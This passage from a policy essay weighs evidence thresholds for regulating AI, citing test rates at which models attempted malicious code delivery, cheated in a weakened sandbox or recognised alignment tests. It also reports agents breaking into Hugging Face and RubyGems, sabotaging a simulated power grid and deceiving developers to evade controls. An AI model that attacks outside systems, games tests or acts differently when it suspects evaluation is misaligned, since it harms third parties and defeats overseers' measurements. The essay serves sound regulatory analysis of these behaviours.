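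| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
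| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly refrained because the target was out of bounds. That is more reassuring, but its reasoning also showed more awareness of being tested than that of earlier Anthropic models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the fall from 60% to almost zero in Anthropic's later models is real improvement.

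GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate how often it would attack real people. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. However, its instructions did not permit the attacks even in a simulation.

Mythos 5's 60% is also much higher than the 21% in the original runs, even though the replay counted only attempts to deliver malicious code, while Anthropic counted any out-of-bounds action that affected real people or organizations. The rate was probably higher because the researchers designed the new exercises around this behavior and started each one with the model already stuck. The 60% shows that the incident was not a fluke, but it doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 attacks strangers in hacking tasks generally, let alone in ordinary office work.

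### Ratios between models

Comparing two models in the same test avoids some of these problems. If an artificial scenario raises both models' rates by the same factor, the ratio between them does not change. Mythos 5's rate in the weakened sandbox was about 13 times that of Mythos 5.2. Such a comparison helps a regulator mainly because the lower rate shows what developers can achieve. A company would struggle to argue that cheating in 63% of runs is unavoidable when a competitor's model cheats in 0.8%.

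The ratio between two models' rates is unreliable when the lower rate rests on very few events. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate in Gray Swan's test is about 78 times GPT-6.2 Astra's. If those rates came from 78 runs in 125 and 1 run in 125, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 11 to 550. Gemini 3.8 Flash would clearly be worse, but the size of the difference would be very uncertain.

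A ratio can also change with the scenarios, as Cantor and colleagues' table shows for apps and APIs. It will mislead if one model recognizes the test more often than the other. Like a relative risk, it does not show how common the behavior is.

A lawyer also cannot put such a ratio into the doubling rule. This mistake is likely with the *JAMA Psychiatry* study, which found that the free version of ChatGPT's replies to prompts typical of psychosis had 43 times the odds of a less appropriate rating than its replies to neutral prompts. This figure compares two kinds of prompts, not users with non-users. It is also an odds ratio, not a ratio of rates. If 2% of neutral prompts received a poor reply, an odds ratio of 43 would mean that about 47% of the psychosis prompts did, or 23 times as many. Psychiatric News Alert gives a figure of 9 for GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version. That suggests an improvement,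 but part of the difference could come from how each version handled the neutral prompts.

### Hazard and harm

Even a perfectly measured rate describes only a model's behavior, not the harm it causes. A chatbot's reply injures someone only if a vulnerable person asks the question, receives the bad reply, and ends up worse off than they would have been without it. Some of the replies that Cantor and colleagues counted as direct contain facts available in public health statistics, such as the most common method of suicide in the United States. They did not try to determine whether such replies make a suicide attempt more likely.

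With agents, the hazard is closer to the harm, because a break-in is already an injury. The amount of damage still depends on how often attacks succeed, which can change while the propensity to attack stays the same. Suppose a model attempts an attack in 5% of the tasks that offer an opening, and 1% of its attacks succeed. If a later version attempts attacks equally often but succeeds 20% of the time, it will do 20 times as much damage, and its score on a test that counts attempts will not change. AISI has given a similar warning about cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A regulator that tracks only how often models misbehave would miss the increase in damage, so it also needs tests of what models can do.

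## How strong the evidence must be before acting

Studies, incident reports and tests can raise or lower the probability that a behavior is harmful, but they seldom prove it either way. How probable the harm must be before a regulator acts depends on how bad it would be to restrict a harmless behavior or allow a harmful one.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the behavior is harmful. If the regulator acts against a behavior that is really harmless, society bears a cost *C*, such as the loss of a useful product. If it leaves a harmful behavior alone, society bears a cost *H*. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of waiting is *p* × *H*. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

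*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

| Size of *H* | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One third of *C* | 75% |
| Equal to *C* | 50% |
| 9 times *C* | 10% |
| 99 times *C* | 1% |

In 1968, the law professor John Kaplan proposed an equivalent formula for verdicts, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* explains. The usual civil standard, "more likely than not", is the special case in which the two mistakes are equally bad.

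In a lawsuit over money, a mistaken verdict for the plaintiff is as bad as one for the defendant, because either costs one side what it gives the other. Regulating by mistake and failing to regulate by mistake are rarely equally bad for society. *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation* (Page, 1983) gives the example of a drug for nausea in pregnancy that may cause birth defects. Ten million women each get relief worth $30, so a mistaken ban would cost $300 million. If the drug does cause defects, it injures 1,000 children at a cost of $1 million each, or $1 billion in total. Subtracting the $300 million of relief leaves a net cost of $700 million for mistakenly keeping the drug on the market. A ban is therefore justified if the probability that the drug causes defects is above 300/(300 + 700), or 30%.

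A threshold that low produces many false alarms. Page considers 1,000 such drugs, of which 300 have a 10% probability of being harmful, 500 have a 40% probability and 200 have an 80% probability. Banning the last two groups would remove 340 harmless drugs and leave 30 harmful ones on sale. A 50% threshold would remove only 40 harmless drugs but leave 230 harmful ones on sale. That is fewer mistakes (270 instead of 370), but by Page's figures they would cost $173 billion instead of $123 billion. A regulator with a long record of false alarms may therefore have set its threshold correctly.

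### Deterrence and chilling

The formula treats companies' conduct as fixed, but companies that know the threshold will adjust to it. Kaplow (2012) explains in *Burden of Proof* that a lower threshold deters harmful conduct but also chills useful conduct that a court might mistake for harmful. The best threshold can therefore be far above 50% if the harm is small and hard to deter and much useful activity is at risk, or far below 50% if the harm is extreme and easy to deter and little useful activity is at risk.

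These effects matter most when a court punishes past conduct. When an agency decides whether to allow a future activity, such as selling a new drug or driving a car, Kaplow's analysis comes close to the formula above. For example, an examiner should be more certain that a driver is safe before issuing a license to carry hazardous cargo than before issuing an ordinary license.

Withdrawing an AI model stops its use and also affects what every developer builds next. A rough way to account for the effect on developers is to add the useful activity it discourages to *C* and the harm it deters elsewhere to *H*. If *H* is 9 times *C*, the threshold is 10%. It rises to 18% if the discouraged activity doubles *C*, and falls to about 5% if deterrence doubles *H* instead.

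A low threshold could discourage safety testing. If a single bad result could lead to a recall, a developer has a reason not to run the test, or not to record the result. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies not to record dangers in documents that an opposing lawyer might obtain. A regulator that wants to act on test results should therefore make the tests compulsory.

### A separate threshold for each action

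The MIT notes mention that Kaplan's formula can be difficult to apply in court because a court often cannot find someone partly liable in proportion to the evidence. A regulator has intermediate options, each with its own costs and benefits. The invented figures below are for a behavior that would do $1 billion of damage if harmful.

| Action | Cost of the action | Harm it would prevent | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the action above |
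|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | $1 million | $100 million | 1% | – |
| Require warnings and monitoring | $20 million | $200 million | 10% | 19% |
| Restrict a use | $100 million | $500 million | 20% | 27% |
| Withdraw the model | $500 million | $1 billion | 50% | 80% |

As in Page's example, *H* is the harm prevented minus the cost of the action, so each threshold in the fourth column is the cost divided by the harm prevented. Demanding information prevents harm only indirectly, by letting the regulator take the right action sooner, but it costs so little that a 1% suspicion of harm is enough to justify it.

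The last column is the better guide to choosing between actions. At a probability of 70%, withdrawing the model is better than doing nothing, but restricting one use is better still. Restriction would prevent half the harm for a fifth of the cost. Withdrawal would prevent another $500 million of harm but cost another $400 million, so it is worth the extra cost only if the probability is above 80%. A regulator that asks only whether the evidence is strong enough for a ban will sometimes ban a product when it should have restricted it.

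Withdrawing a model can also do more harm than it first appears. The US order aimed at foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led to every customer being cut off within hours, as Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insuring AI systems, warns that the sudden loss of a widely used model may change many businesses' risks at once. Companies may do much more than an order requires, so a regulator should estimate *C* from how they will respond.

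### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Much of the argument about evidence and AI policy looks different once people specify which action they mean. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) calls for strong evidence before governments adopt highly committal policy. Written during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, it warns that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

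In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues for keeping to existing regulation until researchers understand what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. He points out that many people called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models have since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. That was a fair point about GPT-2 in 2024, but AI agents have since broken into other organizations' systems. Casado has acknowledged that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias, according to Fortune (2024).

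Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure, and a good record may be weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions and exploded on its tenth. By the calculation behind the rule of three, nine flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

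They add that companies fund much AI research, and that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it. Bias can also overstate harm. Press coverage, for example, probably exaggerates how often chatbot cases end in death. Biased evidence is therefore a better reason to collect more evidence than to assume the worst.

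Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now, which is their main proposal. Their 15 measures include registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks.

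Bommasani and colleagues want much of the same information. They support more transparency, reporting of harm after release and testing for dangerous capabilities, and say a registry of capable models might help. So both groups would accept light measures that produce evidence, and both see a case for requiring stronger evidence before the most burdensome ones. They largely agree about the first and last rows of the table.

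Bommasani and colleagues disagree more with Casper and colleagues about how burdensome the process rules are. Many proposals cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues object that no solid evidence supports the thresholds in current policies, and they want research on how much disclosure is worth the burden. Casper and colleagues answer that if a registration rule covers the wrong companies, it only creates some unnecessary paperwork. That is convincing for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which take skilled people and time. Critics also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that informing policymakers' decisions is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

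Casado's position is harder to reconcile with theirs. If he means that disclosure rules should also wait for research on what AI adds to existing risks, researchers may have to work without information that only those rules would produce.

Gathering evidence first can also take so long that the harm happens before any rule can prevent it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favors starting with transparency laws and using what they reveal to write binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that this is sensible in principle but dangerously slow, given Amodei's own estimate that powerful AI is one or two years away. One remedy is to decide on responses in advance. Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that would match specific capabilities or harms to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a finding is could still agree on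 what to do if it occurs. Casper and colleagues object that the proposal is too vague for anyone to tell when it is complete, and this will remain a problem until someone specifies which findings would trigger which responses.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds beyond existing technology. Bommasani and colleagues suggest comparing AI models with tools such as search engines. An action prevents only harm that would not have happened anyway, so if a search engine supplies the same dangerous instructions as a chatbot, withdrawing the chatbot prevents little harm. Marginal risk therefore belongs in the estimate of *H*. It is as uncertain as the other inputs, and a regulator does not need to prove it before taking an action that imposes little burden.

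*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk, the increase in risk due to AI, for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI would create, such as a system escaping human control. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths adds far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Counting excess cases is better than relying on relative risk for the same reason.

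Choosing the baseline is the hard part. If developers compare each new model with the last one, each increase in risk may look small. Suppose each release raises a risk by 5%, and a regulator objects only to increases above 10%. After 15 releases the risk will have doubled without the regulator ever objecting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most developers' safety frameworks compare new models with existing AI.

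Withdrawing only Fable 5 would probably have prevented little harm, because other models could do the most serious part of what officials feared from it. But every developer could make the same argument about its own model, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A regulator can avoid this by estimating what a rule would prevent if it applied to all similar models, and by measuring risk against a fixed baseline from before such models existed.

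*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases the scrutiny of models that anyone can download on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists. Models more capable than the best closed models would face the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring, while those well below that level would need only simple checks. This concentrates effort on the releases likely to add the most risk. But as the best closed models improve, the threshold for close scrutiny rises with them, so a model that would have alarmed regulators two years earlier could pass with only simple checks.

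### Precaution and its risks

Under the precautionary principle, governments need not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies it to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions would also shift the burden of proof by forbidding an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks too. Banning a chatbot might leave some distressed people with nobody to talk to. If the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both the chatbot and the ban, so it gives no guidance.

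Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that precautions should be proportionate. Under the European Commission's guidance from 2000, officials should match measures to the level of protection they want, examine the advantages and disadvantages of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as new data arrive. This answers Sunstein's objection, but it means officials can no longer use the principle to decide whether to act without weighing those advantages and disadvantages. The principle is then close to the threshold formula, in which a low probability of harm can justify action if the possible harm is large enough.

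The comparison is hardest when nobody can estimate the probability. Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, call estimates of the risk from human-level AI meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) suggests comparing the worst outcome of releasing a system with the worst outcome of withholding it, including the benefits people would lose. It says regulators should step in when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent, but offers no test for when that is. Even a regulator that leaves a behavior alone is treating its probability of harm as below the threshold. The regulator doesn't need an exact figure, because if the threshold is 1%, it only has to judge whether the probability is higher than that.

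The legal scholar Noam Kolt argued in 2024 that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to worst-case outcomes, which people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook. An ordinary probability-weighted average already gives them a lot of weight. If a behavior has a 99% chance of doing $100 million of damage and a 1% chance of doing $100 billion, the average is about $1.1 billion, 11 times the likely figure. Officials' tendency to overlook rare disasters is a better reason to make sure they include that 1% chance than to give it extra weight.

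### Three illustrations

The following cases apply the graded rule. Every figure is invented, including the probabilities, and the costs are in millions of dollars.

| Case | Action | Cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Threshold | Probability of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot linked to self-harm | Require crisis protections | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 30% |
| | Withdraw | 2,000 | 2,500 | 80% | 30% |
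| Agent that broke into outside systems | Isolate and monitor hacking tests | 2 | 100 | 2% | 63% |
| | Withdraw | 500 | 100 | None | 63% |
| Grave behavior seen only in tests | Bar from critical infrastructure | 40 | 16,000 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| | Withdraw | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10% | 0.5% |

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 10 million users, and the regulator would expect them to have 5,000 serious self-harm injuries a year without it. Studies find a relative risk of 1.5, which means 2,500 more injuries a year, and the regulator values each injury at $1 million. Because the studies may be biased, the regulator puts the probability that the chatbot causes the increase at 30%. (This is different from the excess fraction, which assumes that the chatbot is the cause.) Crisis protections that prevent 1,000 of the injuries easily pass a cost-benefit test, even though the risk has not doubled.

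Even certainty about causation would not justify withdrawal here, because once the protections are in place, withdrawal would prevent another $1.5 billion of harm but cost another $1.9 billion. The chatbot's value to its users matters more than better evidence. If withdrawal cost only $500 million in total, it would be better than the protections at any probability above 27%, and the regulator's 30% would be enough. The relative risk matters too. If it were 1.1, there would be only 500 extra injuries, and protections that prevented the same share of them would be justified only at a probability of at least 50%.

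When logs show that an agent has broken into outside systems once, the remaining uncertainty is whether it will do so again. Suppose the break-in happened during a hacking test, after a million similar tasks, and the agent will do another million before the developer can fix the problem. If the true rate is one in a million, there is a 63% chance of at least one more break-in. But one event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 2.5% to over 99%. Isolating the tests is worth its cost even at the bottom of this range. Withdrawing the agent is not worth its cost even if another break-in is certain, because withdrawal costs five times as much as the damage it would prevent.

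The answer would change if the break-in had happened during ordinary work for a customer, because isolating the tests would then prevent nothing. It would also change if the agent could reach systems such as a hospital's. If both were true and another break-in could do $1 billion of damage, the threshold for withdrawal would be 50%. The regulator's best estimate would exceed that threshold, but the low end of its range would not. In that case, it would be worth paying for a better measurement of the rate and restricting the agent's access to outside systems in the meantime.

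**A grave behavior seen only in tests.** An agent sabotages the controls of a simulated power grid, but nobody has seen it do anything similar in real use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence for policy should include simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harm. A regulator that waited for observed harm in this case would not act until the agent had caused a blackout.

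The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the test was unrealistic, in which case the probability of real sabotage is 0.01%. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the test is informative, in which case the probability is 2.5%. The weighted average is about 0.5%, twice the 0.25% threshold for keeping the agent away from critical infrastructure. Page shows why the average is the right figure to use. A regulator that asked only whether the probability was more likely than not to exceed the threshold would answer no and leave the agent in place, ignoring how much higher the probability is if the test is informative.

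More realistic tests could reverse the decision. If they led the regulator to put the chance of an unrealistic result at 95%, the average would fall to about 0.13% and the regulator should lift the restriction. The decision depends just as much on the estimated damage. If the regulator assumed a disaster 100 times as damaging, the threshold for withdrawal would fall from 10% to 0.1% with no new evidence about the agent. A regulator that relies on a very large *H* should therefore have to explain how the disaster would happen and why it would do that much damage.

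## The thresholds written into existing law

A regulator can rarely choose its own threshold of evidence, because the statute it enforces usually sets one. The statute usually states this threshold in words rather than numbers, so officials and courts have to decide how much evidence it requires. Older US laws on pollution, drugs and cars have settled some of the questions that are only beginning to arise under AI laws.

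### Lead in gasoline and benzene at work

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare." The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the agency first had to prove that lead from cars had harmed people. Proving this would have been difficult, because people also took in lead from food, water and paint.

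A federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). It reasoned that danger depends on the probability and severity of harm, so a small chance of a grave harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one. Because the statute was meant to prevent harm and the science was uncertain, the court did not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect." It also let the EPA rely on several inconclusive studies taken together. This reasoning resembles the threshold formula, but the court was defining danger, not weighing it against the cost of removing lead.

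The Supreme Court was stricter four years later. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It knew that benzene caused leukemia at much higher levels, and it assumed that no level was safe. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion required OSHA to show first that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk" to health. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might be. OSHA could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. After the ruling, OSHA estimated the risk numerically and adopted the same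 limit again in 1987.

The two tests can lead to opposite decisions. In the earlier example of an agent that sabotaged a simulated power grid, there was an 80% chance that the probability of real sabotage was 0.01% and a 20% chance that it was 2.5%. If a 0.1% risk counts as significant, a regulator applying the Benzene test would have to leave the agent alone, because there is only a 20% chance that the risk is that high. Under *Ethyl*, the regulator could act on the average probability, about 0.5%, and the severity of a blackout. Page's argument for using the average applies here, and *Ethyl* is the better model for rare disasters.

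A US agency that regulated AI could not count on a court to read its statute as generously as the *Ethyl* court read the EPA's. Those judges accepted the agency's interpretation of "will endanger," but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. A legislature that wants a precautionary threshold should therefore write it into the statute. Congress did so in 1977, when it amended the Clean Air Act to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

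### Drug warnings and vehicle recalls

The FDA's labeling rules set different thresholds for different parts of a drug's label. A manufacturer lists a side effect if there is "some basis to believe" that the drug causes it. The manufacturer must add a warning about a serious hazard once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association," even if nobody has definitely established that the drug causes it. The FDA can require the most serious warnings, especially those about death or serious injury, to appear in a box at the top of the label. A boxed warning normally rests on data from patients, but serious harm in animals may be enough when no such data exist.

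A threshold this low produces some mistaken warnings, but the FDA can easily reverse them, as it did with the warning about suicidal thoughts on weight-loss drug labels. If the same rule applied to chatbots, the existing case reports and chat logs would probably justify a warning that heavy use may worsen delusions in people who already have them. This evidence would fall far short of proving general causation in court.

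Vehicle recalls depend on counting failures. *United States v. General Motors* (1975) concerned pickup truck wheels that broke, in some cases after owners had overloaded the trucks with campers. The appeals court held that a part is defective if it suffers a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, which includes misuse the manufacturer could have foreseen. The government did not have to explain why the wheels broke. The court considered how often the part failed, how often comparable parts failed, and how important the part was to safety, and it set no fixed number. To order a recall, the government must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents.

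This test would suit AI agents quite well. A regulator could compare an agent's rate of break-ins with that of competing models, act after fewer failures when the consequences are worse, and treat common jailbreaks as foreseeable misuse. It would not have to explain what inside the model produced the behavior. The test suits psychological harm less well because a suicidal crisis, unlike a broken wheel, is not recognizable on its own as a product failure. A regulator could count dangerous replies instead, as long as it did not treat each one as an injury.

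| Action | Evidence required | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a fuel additive (*Ethyl*) | Danger to health, judged by probability and severity together | EPA |
| Tighten a workplace limit (Benzene case) | A significant risk, more likely than not | OSHA |
| Add a drug warning | Reasonable evidence of a causal association | The manufacturer must act on it, and the FDA can require a change |
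| Recall a vehicle | A significant number of failures and an unreasonable safety risk | The government |
| Win damages in a toxic tort case | The exposure more likely than not caused this person's harm | The injured person |

### Why an agency's action does not prove a plaintiff's case

Plaintiffs have often tried to use an agency's decision as proof of causation. In *Allen v. Pennsylvania Engineering* (1996), the family of a hospital maintenance worker blamed his fatal brain cancer on ethylene oxide, a gas hospitals use to sterilize equipment. Their experts pointed out that several agencies classed the gas as a carcinogen. The Fifth Circuit upheld the exclusion of this testimony, explaining that agencies try to prevent exposure to harmful substances, so their threshold of proof is "reasonably lower than that appropriate in tort law." A finding that a substance causes cancer also does not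 establish that it causes brain cancer.

Two cases from 2002, *Hollander v. Sandoz* and *Rider v. Sandoz*, concerned women who had strokes after taking Parlodel to stop producing breast milk. In 1994, the FDA had moved to withdraw approval for this use, and the manufacturer had stopped selling the drug for it. Both appeals courts refused to treat the FDA's decision as proof that Parlodel causes strokes. The Eleventh Circuit wrote in *Rider* that an agency "may choose to err on the side of caution," whereas a court has to check whether the scientific evidence is reliable.

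The threshold formula supports these decisions. Women can stop producing milk without a drug, so a mistaken withdrawal would have done patients little harm. If mistakenly leaving Parlodel on the market for this use would have been nine times as bad as mistakenly withdrawing it, the FDA would have been right to act at any probability above 10%. A court could then infer from the FDA's decision only that the agency put the probability above 10%, while the plaintiffs had to prove that it was above 50%.

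The studies behind an agency's decision are evidence, and a court should judge them on their merits. An agency's finding is also more informative if the agency had to meet a stricter test. If OSHA finds that a substance more likely than not poses a significant risk, that finding strongly supports general causation, but it doesn't show what made a particular worker ill.

Inconclusive evidence can support a claim that a manufacturer failed to warn of a possible risk. *Scientific Uncertainty and Causation in Tort Law* (Geistfeld, 2001) gives the example of a consumer with cancer who has animal and laboratory studies of a product but no population study. If she claims that the manufacturer should have warned her that the product causes cancer, she must prove that it does. But if she claims that it should have warned her that the product *might* cause cancer, she needs to show only a reasonable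 scientific basis for the suspicion. Geistfeld argues that whether the product caused her own cancer then mainly affects the damages, and that courts should not require a population study at that stage. A regulator's warning about a chatbot could likewise be good evidence of what the developer knew, but weak evidence that the chatbot injured a particular user.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to Springlex's *Article 79 Procedure at national level for dealing with AI systems*. This definition is close to the idea of danger in *Ethyl*. But most of the Act's thresholds concern a particular step, such as reporting an incident or correcting a model.

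Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider, meaning a developer that puts a system on the market, to report serious incidents involving its high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and in medical devices. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link," and within 15 days of learning of the incident, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days, so the Act requires less evidence when the harm is worse. The Commission, the EU's executive body, considers an indirect link sufficient, as when a system's incorrect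 medical analysis contributes to an injury, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that define the category.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
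| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The regulation did not postpone Article 73 itself, but its reporting duty will probably have little effect until providers know which systems it covers. General-purpose chatbots are not on the list of high-risk uses. A separate duty in Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk," to report serious incidents without undue delay.

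Articles 90 to 93 set out what the Commission can do about such models. An independent scientific panel may send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert if it has "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, according to Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information without evidence of harm, as long as it states the legal basis and purpose of the request. Under Article 92, the AI Office may run its own tests on a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if the company's information is not enough to judge whether it has complied.

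The European Commission's *Article 93* sets the highest evidentiary threshold. It lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level." "Serious" appears to describe the severity of the risk, and "substantiated" the strength of the evidence. Evidence can substantiate a concern without showing that harm is more likely than not, so this threshold is probably lower than the one in the Benzene case. No court has yet interpreted it.

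The phrase applies only to measures that reduce a risk. The next item in the same article lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, subject only to the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate." On a literal reading, the most drastic step has no evidentiary threshold of its own. The word "necessary" and the EU's principle of proportionality should still require the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. That would resemble the earlier comparison of a withdrawal with the next-best option, but the rule would be clearer if it stated this requirement. The Commission can also settle a case without a recall by first holding a "structured dialogue" in which, according to ai-act-law.eu, the provider may offer commitments to reduce the risk.

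### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term is narrowly defined. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It also covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control of a model.

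The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less damage than that. It might still qualify under a fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A chatbot that contributed to one user's suicide would probably not qualify either.

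New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has a similar definition but a shorter deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." The governor's amendments removed that ban, so neither state's law contains a threshold for taking a model off the market.

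California dealt with chatbots and suicide in a different law, SB 243, which since January 2026 has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The legislature didn't have to prove that chatbots cause suicides before passing it. An agency has to meet the evidence threshold in its statute, but a legislature can impose a general rule on whatever evidence it finds persuasive, as long as it respects constitutional rights.

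| Action | Evidence required | Who must show or judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Report a serious incident with a high-risk system (EU, Article 73) | A causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one | Provider |
| Alert the AI Office (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk | Scientific panel |
| Demand information about a model (Article 91) | None about harm | Commission |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | AI Office |
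| Ask a provider to reduce a risk (Article 93) | A serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Commission |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Commission |
| Fine a model's provider (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach of the rules | Commission |
| Report a critical safety incident (California) | An event that fits the definition | Developer |
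| Report a critical safety incident (New York) | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | Developer |

Most of these steps gather information and require little evidence. But the reporting thresholds have a weakness, because the company that would suffer from a report decides whether an event meets them.

### The first test of the EU rules

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became known days before that date.

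The process began when both companies told EU officials about the incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The threshold at this stage was whether an incident was "serious," and OpenAI seems to have set it high. It reported the Hugging Face break-in but filed no formal report about a case in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made that case public, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The researchers said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum.

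Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The law's definition focuses on injuries, damage and violated rights, so an agent that breaks into a system but does no harm may not be covered. This is a poor threshold for a regulator that wants early warning, because the damage from such break-ins depends partly on luck.

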